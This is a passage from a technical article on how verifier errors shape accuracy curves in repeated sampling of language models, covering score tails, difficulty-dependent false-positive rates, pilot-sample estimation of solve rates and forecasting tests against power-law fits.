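A beta distribution, which is restricted to values between 0 and 1, can match the same means and spreads. Fitting one to each group gives a local precision that rises to 100% at the maximum score, so accuracy would increase steadily with the sample count. The unrestricted Gaussian and the beta therefore predict opposite limits for accuracy, 0% and 100%, despite having identical means and spreads.

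Neither prediction shows what would happen with a real verifier. *UniScale* concludes from its data that the verifier gives a reliable signal for ranking answers and does not systematically score wrong answers highly. But the statistics pool 210 questions and 168 configurations, while selection compares answers to a single question. Means and spreads also do not show how many wrong answers receive the very highest scores.

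If some answers tie at the maximum score of 1.0, they form the top band, and the ceiling is the share of them that are correct. An engineer can measure this share without fitting a curve if the pilot contains enough answers with that score.

### Two meanings of a heavy tail

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also relates tail shape to the risk of oversampling, but uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. It scales scores between 0 and 1 and assumes that the share of answers within a small distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). A large κ means many answers score close to 1, which the paper calls a heavy tail. In extreme-value theory, such scores belong to the Weibull family because they have a fixed maximum, however many lie near it.

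The analysis uses an upper bound on how much true reward a selection rule loses compared with an ideal one. The bound supports a strong preference for the highest scores when such scores are rare (small κ), and a more cautious weighting when many answers score close to the maximum. The method estimates κ for each prompt and adjusts the weighting to match. In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 samples, ordinary best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while the most cautious rule leveled off early.

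To estimate κ, Hsu and colleagues use the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails from the most extreme observations. For scores in descending order r₁, r₂ and so on, it takes the top K scores and computes

κ̂ = (1/K) · Σ ln( (1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_i) )

with the sum running from i = 1 to K. They set K to about the square root of the sample count, so 49 samples provide only seven top scores, and they warn that the estimate can be noisy below 50 samples. It is also undefined if any answer scores exactly 1, because the formula then divides by zero.

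The main limitation of κ for predicting a peak is that it describes right and wrong answers together. In the beta fits to the *UniScale* statistics, κ is about 4 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones. Right answers dominate near the maximum score, so more samples help. If the two distributions were swapped, wrong answers would dominate there and accuracy would fall towards zero, yet the combined scores would still have a κ of about 4 near the maximum. Yano and colleagues similarly object that selection can keep improving with a heavy overall tail if that tail consists mostly of right answers. Predicting whether accuracy will rise or fall therefore requires separate tails for right and wrong answers, or at least enough labels near the maximum to tell which group is more common there.

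## When hard problems decline before easy ones

Whether a low solve rate causes accuracy to fall as samples are added depends on the selection rule. People often explain falling accuracy by saying that hard problems decline first. If a model rarely solves a problem, wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and extra samples mostly give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Stroebl and colleagues argue similarly that problems needing more attempts tend to be harder, and so more prone to false positives. For top-score selection, this explanation holds only if the verifier also separates right answers from wrong ones less well on hard problems, an assumption that usually goes unstated.

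### Accept/reject selection, voting and penalties

Under accept/reject selection, a low solve rate lowers the maximum accuracy but never makes accuracy fall as samples are added. If t is larger than f, accuracy also levels off later on hard problems than on easy ones, because fewer of their answers pass. If the system submits a rejected answer when none passes, the solve rate affects how much accuracy changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

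Voting comes closest to supporting the claim that hard problems decline first, since on two-answer tasks it lowers accuracy only on problems solved less than half the time. The hardest of these do not lose the most, however. For a problem with solve rate p, going from one vote to three lowers accuracy by p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is 9.6 percentage points at p = 0.21 but only one point at p = 0.01, where there is almost no accuracy left to lose. When many answers are possible, a low solve rate may do no harm. A problem with p = 0.2 gains from voting if the wrong answers are so scattered that none of them reaches 20%.

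When wrong submissions carry a penalty, later attempts get worse because most of the easy tasks have already left the pool. In Stroebl and colleagues' two-group model of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 16% on the first attempt to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The verifier does not change between attempts, and on any single hard task the share is 63% at every attempt.

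Stroebl and colleagues found that this rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, but they could find no intuitive reason for the difference. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that a stronger model solves its easy tasks within an attempt or two, leaving the hard ones.

### A low solve rate alone delays the peak

Yano and colleagues show that under top-score selection, a problem's solve rate does not affect whether a second sample helps. The solve rate does affect where accuracy peaks, but in the examples below, accuracy peaks later on harder problems, contrary to the claim that they decline first.

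The table shows top-score accuracy, computed from the exact formula, for four invented problems with Gaussian scores. In all four, the scores of right answers have a spread of 1 and those of wrong answers have a spread of 1.5. The problems differ only in solve rate and mean gap.

| Sample count | p = 0.5, gap 2 | p = 0.05, gap 2 | p = 0.5, gap 0.5 | p = 0.05, gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
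| 3 | 76.3% | 11.1% | 55.6% | 6.2% |
| 25 | 87.0% | 24.2% | 38.7% | 3.1% |
| 70 | 86.1% | 26.0% | 26.8% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 83.2% | 24.1% | 13.7% | 0.6% |

With a gap of 2, accuracy peaks near 25 samples when p = 0.5 and near 70 when p = 0.05. Accuracy on the hard problem is much lower throughout, but it keeps improving after accuracy on the easy one has started to decline. At 25 samples, there is still a 28% chance that no answer to the hard problem is right, and more samples reduce that chance.

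The tail-share rule leads to the same conclusion. About 5.5% of right answers score above the point where local precision is highest, compared with 0.8% of wrong ones. When right answers are rarer, it therefore takes a larger pool to find an answer above that point. The rule's estimate rises from 32 samples at p = 0.5 to 95 at p = 0.05. It levels off at 122 as p approaches zero, because almost all the answers above that point are then wrong.

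This effect does not require Gaussian scores. In the three-band example from the start, where the solve rate p is 0.1, accuracy peaks at 14 samples. With the same score distributions for right and wrong answers, the peak moves to 6 samples at p = 0.5 and to 16 at p = 0.05.

### What happens when the verifier is weaker

A mean gap of 0.5 makes accuracy peak earlier, as the last two columns of the table show. The peak comes at three samples on both problems, at 55.6% for p = 0.5 and 6.2% for p = 0.05. On the hard problem, accuracy is lower with 25 samples than with one.

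When the gap between the mean scores of right and wrong answers is smaller, the score at which an answer is most likely to be right falls from 3.6 to 0.9 points above the mean of the wrong answers. More than a quarter of all answers score higher than that, so even a pool of four will usually contain one. The first few samples also improve accuracy less, because a random right answer outscores a random wrong one only 61% of the time, compared with 87% when the gap is 2.

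Hard problems decline first if they have the smaller gap. If the verifier is weaker on the easy problem, the order reverses, and the easy problem peaks at three samples while the hard one improves until about 70. To predict which will decline first, an engineer needs to know how verifier accuracy varies with difficulty.

### Evidence from language-model judges

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Variation in Verification*. They used 15 language models, each as both a generator and a verifier, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Every generator answered every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty score is its average solve rate across all generators, so a high score means an easy problem. The verifiers then judged eight answers per generator and problem, half of them correct where possible.

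Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers' true-positive rate rose steadily across four difficulty groups, from the hardest problems to the easiest, while the false-positive rate showed no consistent trend. Verifiers therefore separate right answers from wrong ones less well on hard problems, mainly because they reject more right answers. The study did not find that verifiers accept more wrong answers on hard problems, which is the popular explanation for the decline.

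One proposed explanation is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking. Its own answer is more often wrong on hard problems, so it rejects correct answers that disagree with it. Another language model read the verifiers' reasoning and found such mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. The true-positive rate, which is the share of correct answers a verifier accepts, also fell with difficulty for reasoning models and for the larger Qwen3-235B, although extended reasoning changed how well verifiers caught wrong answers.

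Zhou and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate (t) and the share of wrong answers rejected (1 − f). For yes-or-no verdicts, this equals the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, counting ties as half. On mathematics problems with average solve rates between 10% and 30%, balanced accuracy leveled off at around 0.65 even for the strongest verifiers, so t exceeded f by only about 0.3. On reasoning problems of similar difficulty it was below 0.5, so on average the verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. On such a problem, a system that falls back on rejected answers when none are accepted would lose accuracy with every extra sample.

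These results support the missing premise for yes-or-no verdicts, but whether accuracy peaks on a single problem when the top-scored answer is selected depends on graded scores, especially the highest ones. A verifier might accept fewer right answers on hard problems and still give its highest scores mostly to right answers. A judge's graded scores may also separate right answers from wrong ones better than its verdicts suggest.

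### Leniency can look like accuracy

Iyengar measured how often eight language-model judges accepted correct and incorrect answers to each GPQA question. The rank correlation with "task difficulty" was 0.54 for the true-positive rate and 0.65 for the false-positive rate. He does not state whether a higher difficulty value means a harder question, but both rates probably rise with the solve rate. He models difficulty as a distribution of solve rates, and he says the same relationship makes another verifier more lenient on easy tasks.

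On either reading, the two rates move in the same direction as difficulty changes, which shows that the judges become more lenient or stricter but not whether they become better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, judges might accept 90% of right answers (t) and 60% of wrong ones (f) on easy questions, but 60% and 30% on hard ones. The difference t − f is 0.3 in both cases, but the ratio f/t falls from 0.67 on easy questions to 0.5 on hard ones. For a question with p = 0.2, the accept/reject ceiling would be 33% with the stricter judging and 27% with the more lenient judging, so being stricter on hard questions would be an advantage.

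On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar reports a correlation of 0.59 between the solve rate for a software issue and the average score that a language-model verifier gives its patches. Some correlation would appear even if the verifier worked equally well on every issue, because issues with higher solve rates have more correct patches, and correct patches score higher.

A comparison between issues shows that leniency also contributes. A right patch outscores a wrong one 79% of the time when the two can come from different issues, and 75% of the time when both come from the same issue. These figures would be about equal if right and wrong patches each had the same score distribution on every issue. The gap suggests that patches for easy issues, including wrong ones, tend to score higher.

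This leniency raises both t and f on easy issues, so it matters for accept/reject selection with a fixed threshold but not for top-score selection, which compares patches for the same issue. A breakdown of the 75% figure by solve rate would test the premise for top-score selection, but Iyengar does not report one.

### Other measures that mislead

*Verification gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solve rate, is another poor test of the premise. Zhou and colleagues found gains of 0.1 or less on the hardest mathematics problems, both for GPT-4o and for a much smaller verifier. But the gain shrinks on hard problems even if the verifier is equally good on easy and hard ones. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the gain is 0.40 at p = 0.5 and only 0.07 at p = 0.01.

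Plain verifier accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verifiers are generally more accurate on benchmarks that models solve more often. A lenient verifier would show this pattern without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones gives the correct verdict 90% of the time when 90% of the answers are right, but only 46% of the time when 10% are right.

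Lu and colleagues also found that verification consistently gave larger gains on mathematical and logical tasks than on the rest of their collection, which includes factual recall and commonsense questions. A difficult logic puzzle may therefore be easier to check than a simple factual question, so solve rates alone are a weak guide to verification gains when a benchmark mixes subjects.

For unit tests, the quality of each test suite also matters. Iyengar found that the public tests for most CodeContests problems accepted no wrong programs, while those for a few problems accepted many. Stroebl and colleagues found that a weak model's accepted programs are wrong more often than a strong model's, and they attribute this largely to a subset of tasks with poor tests. They count a task's tests as poor if fewer than 90% of the accepted programs are correct, as is the case for 70 of 150 HumanEval+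 tasks. That percentage also depends on the solve rate. If the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones, it falls below 90% for any task with a solve rate below 47%.

### Hard problems and weak models

A problem can have few correct samples because it is difficult or because the model is weak, and these two causes affect the verifier differently. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers catch the mistakes of weak models more easily. On mathematics problems, one large verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, had a false-positive rate of 0.32 for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for answers from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

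Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models tend to make an early error and then reason consistently from it, so the finished solution looks sound.

With graded scores, part of this effect may be harmless. Iyengar compared answers to MATH-500 from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter version. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often. When he set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 did. The reward models had mostly given the larger model's answers higher scores overall, which does not affect a choice among one model's answers.

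An engineer comparing problems should keep the model fixed. Otherwise, a low solve rate may come from hard problems, on which verifiers reject more correct answers, or from a weak model, whose wrong answers verifiers reject more easily.

### Why the average can rise while most problems fall

A benchmark average combines the gains and losses on individual problems, and accuracy on hard problems can't fall far because it starts low. In a hypothetical benchmark, every problem has p = 0.05. The verifier is weak on 90% of the problems, with Gaussian scores and a mean gap of 0.5, and perfect on the other 10%.

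| Sample count | Weak verifier (90% of problems) | Perfect verifier (10% of problems) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| 25 | 3.1% | 72.3% | 10.0% |
| 70 | 1.6% | 97.2% | 11.2% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 100.0% | 10.5% |

Accuracy falls on nine out of ten problems after the third sample, but average accuracy keeps rising until about 70 samples. Between three and 70 samples, accuracy drops by less than 5 points on a problem with the weak verifier and rises by 83 points on one with the perfect verifier. One improving problem can therefore offset the losses on about 18 declining ones.

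In real collections of problems, accuracy probably declines immediately on a smaller share. Yano and colleagues compared the average reward-model scores of right and wrong answers on each problem. Wrong answers averaged higher on 11.11% of problem instances, and by at least one point on 3.49%. If scores are roughly Gaussian, a second sample lowers accuracy on the 11.11%. Accuracy on other problems may decline later because the scores of their wrong answers vary more than those of their right answers.

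Losses and gains also canceled out when Iyengar compared one judge call with nine on MATH-500. But that experiment varied the number of verdicts on each answer, so it does not show how often extra samples cause hidden declines.

A visible drop in a benchmark average is more likely to come from problems with moderate or high solve rates and a poor verifier. In the four-problem table, accuracy on the p = 0.5 problem with a gap of 0.5 falls 29 points between 3 and 70 samples, about six times as much as on its p = 0.05 counterpart.

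Grouping the problems in the benchmark above by how often right answers outscore wrong ones would separate the problems where accuracy declines from those where it improves. Grouping them by solve rate, a common way to break down an average, would not help because they all have the same solve rate.

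## Measuring the inputs from a small labelled sample

To group problems by how often right answers outscore wrong ones, an engineer needs labelled answers to each problem. The same labels supply the solve rates, acceptance rates and score distributions that the formulas take as inputs.

### Drawing the pilot

Iyengar draws 8 to 64 answers per problem and records whether each is correct and what verdict or score the verifier gave it. Keeping the raw scores, even for a pass/fail system, lets the engineer try other thresholds without rerunning the verifier. The prompt, sampling settings and verifier should match those of the final system.

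The choice of problems can matter more than the number of answers to each. When Iyengar split 140 CodeContests problems into random halves, true accuracy in the two halves differed by up to 3 to 8 percentage points. Including more problems reduces this error, but drawing more answers per problem does not.

Mistakes in the labels can look like mistakes by the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 tasks in MBPP+, a set of simple programming tasks with extended tests, where every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a fault in how the extended tests compared large numbers. If the researchers had kept those tasks, they would have counted correct programs as false acceptances.

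They also dropped 14 HumanEval+ tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This left no wrongly rejected programs in the data, so the true-positive rate of 1 in their model partly reflects which tasks they kept. They report that dropping the tasks made little difference to their results, but an engineer who needs to measure t should keep such cases.

### Estimating the spread of solve rates

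The share of right answers in a small pilot is a poor estimate of a low solve rate. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will get no right answers in 52% of 32-sample pilots, and a model that solves it 5% of the time will get none in 19% of them. Setting p = 0 after such a pilot means predicting that no amount of sampling will solve the problem.

A beta-binomial model avoids this by using the other problems as a guide. It assumes that solve rates across the benchmark follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The probability of k right answers out of n is then

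C(n, k) · B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. The engineer chooses the a and b that make the counts observed across all problems most likely. Each problem then gets its own distribution of plausible solve rates, a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k.

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits this model to 57 problems and gives the chance that M further attempts include at least one right answer:

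1 − Π (b + n − k + j) / (a + b + n + j)

with the product running from j = 0 to M − 1. Suppose a fit gives a = 0.5 and b = 1, and the model got 0 out of 32 right on one problem. The estimated solve rate is 0.5 / 33.5, or 1.5%, and there is an 82% chance of at least one right answer in the next 1,000.

That figure is too high if some problems are impossible for the model. Iyengar therefore optionally adds a separate group of problems with p = 0, which statisticians call zero inflation. If 10% of problems are impossible and the rest follow the same beta distribution, Bayes' rule gives a 42% chance that a problem with 0 out of 32 is impossible.

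| Further attempts | Chance of a right answer if p = 0 | Beta-binomial | Beta-binomial with 10% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0% | 29% | 17% |
| 100 | 0% | 50% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 82% | 48% |

The pilot reveals impossible problems only indirectly. In this example's plain model, problems with no right answers are twice as common as problems with exactly one, and adding the impossible group raises that ratio to 3.4. But a plain beta distribution with a = 0.29 gives the same ratio, so the fit must rely on problems with more than one right answer to distinguish the two explanations. For large samples, predicted coverage approaches 100% with the plain beta distribution and 90% with the impossible group.

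Real benchmarks can contain problems that no tested system solves. All 175 agent systems in Iyengar's collection failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified. For predictions far beyond the pilot, he also uses a fit that assumes no particular curve and instead assigns weights to 200 possible solve rates, including exactly 0 and exactly 1.

A mixture of several beta distributions is a compromise between the two. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses one to estimate, with error bars, the chance that a model succeeds on all k attempts. Swapping success and failure in its formula gives the chance that all k attempts fail. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fitting a beta distribution to binned observed success rates. In a small pilot, sampling noise makes those rates vary more than the true solve rates, so it is safer to fit the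 binomial counts.

### Acceptance rates for each problem

We estimate the true-positive rate t from the verifier's verdicts on right answers and the false-positive rate f from its verdicts on wrong ones. If p = 0.1, a pilot of 32 samples from one problem contains about three right answers, so we have only about three verdicts for estimating t. The same shortage affects f when p = 0.9, because only about three answers are wrong.

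The remedy is again to combine each problem's data with a distribution fitted across problems. If that distribution for t is a beta with parameters 9 and 1, and the verifier accepted one of a problem's three right answers, the estimate of t for that problem is 10/13, or 77%, instead of 33%. Iyengar's fullest version fits beta distributions for p, t and f, as well as the correlations between them.

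Some problems may have no accepted answers. Stroebl and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per HumanEval+ task from a weak model, Command Light, and many tasks still had none that passed the original tests. They bounded the effect by assuming first that all accepted answers to these tasks would be right, then that all would be wrong. If a fifth of tasks have no accepted answers and precision averages 80% on the others, the overall average lies between 64% and 84%.

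Pooling all the answers to compute one t and one f makes the verifier look better than it is if it is more lenient on easy problems. In the following invented example, t exceeds f by 0.3 on both problems, but with equal numbers of answers to each, the pooled rates are t = 0.84 and f = 0.36, a difference of 0.48.

| Problem | p | t | f | True ceiling | Ceiling from pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
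| Easy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 85.7% | 90.3% |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| Average | | | | 59.5% | 63.6% |

Pooling inflates the difference because most right answers come from the easy problem, where the verifier accepts nearly everything, and most wrong answers come from the hard problem, where it accepts less.

Iyengar found a larger error when he used 32-sample pilots to predict how many percentage points accuracy on GPQA would gain from nine judge calls per answer instead of one.

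| Method | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Pooled acceptance rates | 3.7 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Model of judges, answers and problems | 3.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Each pilot problem's own answers and verdicts | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Using pooled rates overstated the gain about threefold at four samples and twofold at 16 and 64. A more flexible distribution of solve rates did not help, and a statistical model with separate terms for each judge's leniency, each answer's deceptiveness and each problem did little better. The accurate method was also the simplest. It applied the accuracy formula to each pilot problem separately, using that problem's own answers and verdicts, and averaged the results.

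Separate rates for each problem are noisier, so they are not always better. Iyengar chooses between the two versions by fitting both to half of each problem's answers, predicting accuracy at the full pilot size, and keeping the one whose prediction is closer to the accuracy measured there. Using BIC, a standard criterion that scores models on the data used to fit them, led to the wrong version on all three datasets where he tried it.

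### Score distributions and the problem offset

For top-score selection, the engineer needs the score distributions of right and wrong answers within each problem. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is a common summary of how well scores separate the two groups. It equals the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, which is A in the earlier formula for the gain from a second sample.

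On SWE-Bench Verified, the AUC is 0.79 when scores are pooled across issues and 0.75 when they are compared within each issue. The within-issue AUC is the correct one to use in the formula. For a problem with a solve rate of one third, it gives a predicted gain of 11.1 percentage points from a second sample, while the pooled AUC gives 12.9.

Iyengar corrects for the generally higher scores on easy problems by giving each problem an offset. He converts each score s to ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the range near 0 and 1, and models the result as

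score = average for right or wrong answers + problem offset + remainder

He estimates the offsets from the pilot and combines the remainders across problems, keeping right and wrong answers separate. He then shifts the combined distributions by each problem's offset, divides the original 0-to-1 scale into 20 equal bands, and applies the band formula for top-score accuracy.

Two features of this method limit its use for finding a peak. An offset shifts both score distributions but leaves their spreads the same on every problem, and in the Gaussian examples a difference in spread makes accuracy fall. Equal bands can also be too coarse at the top, since all answers scoring above 0.95 land in one band. Narrower bands near the maximum score fix this if the pilot has enough answers to fill them.

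### How far a pilot reaches into the tail

Up to the size of the pilot, an engineer can estimate the top-score curve without fitting any distribution, by averaging accuracy over every possible subset of the labelled answers. Sort a problem's n answers from the lowest score to the highest. The answer in position i wins a subset of size N if the subset contains it and the other N − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its weight in the average is therefore

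C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N)

The highest-scoring answer has weight N/n. With a pilot of n = 32 answers per problem, that single answer determines half of the problem's estimate at N = 16 and all of it at N = 32. Averaging over many problems makes these estimates usable.

For sample counts above the pilot size, the pilot quickly runs short of labelled answers with high enough scores to predict the peak. A peak near 1,000 samples depends on roughly the top 0.1% of scores, and a pilot of 32 answers has only a 3% chance of containing one from that range.

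Adding more problems helps less than it appears to. Sampling 32 pilot answers for each of 500 problems gives 16,000 answers, of which about 16 are in the top 0.1% for their own problem. Almost all of those 16 are among the 500 answers that ranked first in their pilots, but the rankings don't show which ones they are. The share of correct answers among all 500 is a good estimate of accuracy at 32 samples, but it could be very different from the share among the 16.

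To go further, the engineer has to assume something about the tail. Iyengar's offset model assumes that the remainders have the same distribution on every problem, so the highest remainders from the whole benchmark can stand in for the missing scores on each one. Even if that is true, the share of right answers estimated from 16 answers has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. Assuming a Gaussian tail gives a smoother estimate, but the shape of the curve then depends on that assumption.

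This choice made a large difference in Iyengar's data even at 16 samples. With pilots of six patches per issue, his offset model overestimated top-score accuracy at 16 by 2.4 points when it used the observed remainders, and underestimated it by 7.4 points when it used Gaussian tails. Iyengar writes that the estimate went from 5 points too high to 7 too low, but the 5-point error came from the version without offsets.

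When labelling an answer takes much more effort than generating and scoring one, labelling only the top-scoring answers is more efficient. Suppose we draw and score 1,000 answers to each of 30 problems, then label the ten highest-scoring answers to each, for 300 labels in total. A random subset of 300 of a problem's 1,000 answers misses all ten only about 3% of the time, so the labels determine average accuracy on those problems to within about three percentage points at every sample count from 300 to 1,000. Estimating accuracy at smaller counts also requires labelling a random sample of the lower-scoring answers.

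### Measuring again for a new model

The verifier's error rates depend on the model that writes the answers, so rates measured on one model do not apply to another. In the HumanEval+ results described at the start, f rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, yet accepted answers from stronger models are more often right.

The odds that an accepted answer is wrong show when both can hold:

(wrong : right) = ((1 − p) / p) · (f / t)

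If t stays the same, accepted answers from the stronger model are still more reliable whenever (1 − p)/p falls by a factor of more than 21. For example, if the weak model solves a problem 10% of the time, the strong model must solve it more than about 70% of the time for its accepted answers to be more reliable. If the strong model solves it only 50% of the time, 24% of its accepted answers are wrong, compared with 12% for the weak model. The trend that Stroebl and colleagues found across a benchmark can therefore reverse on problems that remain difficult for the stronger model.

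Reusing the old f can produce a badly wrong ceiling. With p = 0.5 and t = 1, an f of 1.5% gives an accept/reject ceiling of 98.5%, and an f of 31% gives 76.3%. In Iyengar's comparison of two Llama models, resetting the reward-model threshold for each model removed most of the difference. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to reset, so the engineer has to measure f again or write stricter tests.

Solve rates change too. Iyengar treated the 175 agent systems as repeated attempts at the same issues and used the oldest systems as the pilot. With small pilots, every forecasting method badly underestimated coverage, because the later systems were much stronger.

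### Fitting the scores without labels

Yano and colleagues avoid labels altogether. They fit a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to the reward-model scores for a single problem, and treat the group with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones. The fit supplies a mean and spread for each group, along with an estimate of the solve rate, and these feed a stopping rule:

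1. Draw and score at least 32 answers.
2. Fit the two groups to all the scores so far.
3. If the lower group has the larger spread, compute the crossover count from the fitted means and spreads.
4. Stop if the number of answers drawn has reached the crossover count. Otherwise, draw another and repeat from step 2, up to a fixed budget.
5. Submit the highest-scoring answer.

The rule has the same faults as the crossover formula, which can put the turn far beyond the actual peak. Repeated checking adds an error in the opposite direction, because a single unusually low estimate can end sampling too early.

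The labels of the two groups can also be reversed. If wrong answers have the higher mean and the smaller spread, accuracy falls at first and recovers later, and the rule may stop before the recovery. Yano and colleagues found this combination in 1.39% of problem instances. In another 9.7%, wrong answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread. The rule then does not stop sampling, although accuracy falls with every sample.

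As a precaution, they suggest stopping only if the two means differ by at least one point. This cuts the harmful cases from 1.39% to 0.40% of instances, and the cases where stopping could help from 70.76% to 57.19%. The rule therefore keeps about 81% of the cases where stopping could help. They describe the 57.19% as the share of possible declines that the rule can still catch, but it is a share of all instances.

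How much one point matters also depends on the reward model. The RAMO reward model's scores for correct GSM8K answers have a spread of 0.7, so one point is a large gap. One point is negligible for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama, whose scores for correct MATH answers have a spread of about 7. A threshold set as a multiple of the spread would transfer better between reward models.

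These percentages come from labelled answers, so they measure how often right answers have the higher mean, not how often the mixture separates right answers from wrong ones. The mixture always returns two groups, even when the pool contains only one kind of answer. At a solve rate of 1%, 72% of 32-answer pools contain no right answers, and the fit splits the wrong answers into two groups and treats one as right.

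Skewed scores can cause the same false split. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K and MATH, most of the reward models produced scores with a long lower tail, for right and wrong answers alike. Two Gaussians can approximate that shape with a narrow high group and a wide low one, the pattern that lets the rule stop. For example, if the fitted groups have means of 8 and 6.5 and spreads of 1 and 1.5, the rule stops at about 90 answers, even if every answer in both groups is wrong.

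Yano and colleagues also tested how well Gaussian curves fit scores for Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3, a Gaussian passed a standard test of fit in 41% of cases for right answers and only 9% for wrong ones. A skewed Gaussian passed in 56% of cases for right answers and 41% for wrong ones. Skewed distributions might therefore reduce false splits, but labels are still needed to check whether the higher-scoring group contains the right answers.

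## How well the predictions match measured curves

To test a prediction, an engineer needs a measured curve that reaches well beyond the pilot. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training verifiers from a model's own right and wrong solutions, estimates best-of-k accuracy by averaging over every subset of k stored answers. It uses the same weights that give a pilot's top-score curve. Averaging over every subset avoids the noise of repeatedly drawing a set of answers and checking the one with the highest score, since those results depend on which answers happen to be drawn.

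### Measuring a curve from stored answers

Suppose a model produces four answers to one problem. Sorted from highest score to lowest, they are wrong, right, wrong and wrong.

- With one sample, accuracy is 1/4, or 25%.
- With two samples, there are six possible pairs. The right answer wins the two pairs that leave out the top answer, so accuracy is 33%.
- With three samples, it wins one of the four possible triples, and accuracy is 25%.
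- With four samples, the top answer always wins and accuracy is 0%.

If several answers share a score and the system breaks ties at random, each answer's correctness counts as the average for the tied group.

The estimator removes the noise from choosing subsets, but not the noise from sampling the pool itself. When N equals the pool size, a single problem's curve must end at 0% or 100%, depending only on whether the top answer is right. The peak in the four-answer example is therefore not evidence that fresh samples would also produce a peak. With n stored answers, the estimate at N is at least as precise as an average over n/N separate sets of N answers. When N is a tenth of the pool size, the standard error for a single problem can still be as high as 16 percentage points, but averaging over 128 problems reduces it to about 1.4.

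Accept/reject selection has an even simpler estimator. If the verifier accepts r of the n stored answers and c of those are right, accuracy at N is

(c/r) · (1 − C(n − r, N) / C(n, N))

The second factor is the chance that a random subset contains an accepted answer. If 20 of 200 stored answers are accepted and 12 of those 20 are right, accuracy at five samples is 24.8%.

### The curves a model has to explain

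Cobbe and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known measured peak, also one of the oldest, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They trained a verifier to rank a model's solutions. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly. For most of their evaluations they used only 100 solutions per problem, which gave most of the benefit with a quarter of the computation needed at the peak.

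The published curve is an average over the test set, so it cannot be used to test any of the models. A test would need solve rates for individual problems and labelled verifier scores from the top of the range. The tail-share rule implies that a peak at 400 samples on a single problem would depend on roughly the top 0.25% of its answers.

Brown and colleagues released the 10,000 answers per problem behind their plateau on MATH, which makes these data much more useful for testing predictions. Other researchers can score the same answers with any verifier and compute the whole curve. Iyengar's tests and those of Yano and colleagues both use this release.

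*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a different effect, in search methods where a verifier also scores partial solutions and discards the weak ones before the model finishes them. As the sample size grows, these methods lose their advantage over ordinary repeated sampling and eventually do worse, because the verifier sometimes discards every path that leads to a right answer. Their accuracy does not have to fall for this to happen, since the accuracy of repeated sampling may rise faster. The formulas for choosing among finished answers do not apply to these methods, because the verifier changes which answers the model finishes.

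The same verifier can produce very different curves on different benchmarks. Iyengar measured top-score selection with Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, accuracy was between 86% and 93% for 4 to 64 samples. On GPQA, it stayed near 43%, below the 46% to 49% reached on the same answers with a single call to a language-model judge.

### Forecasts against a fitted power law

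Iyengar ran the broadest set of forecasting tests. He fitted his model to a small pilot, predicted accuracy at larger sample counts, and checked the predictions against held-out answers. The main alternative was a power law of the kind Brown and colleagues fitted to coverage, in which the logarithm of accuracy is proportional to a power of N. It uses only the pilot's accuracy curve, not information about the verifier's errors.

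The table gives the absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the sample counts beyond the pilot. The last column uses each problem's pilot rates without combining them with data from other problems.

| Setting | Rule | Iyengar's model | Power law | Raw pilot rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | Accept/reject | 1.9 | 7.6 | – |
| CodeContests, public tests | Accept/reject | 2.13 | 2.77 | 5.54 |
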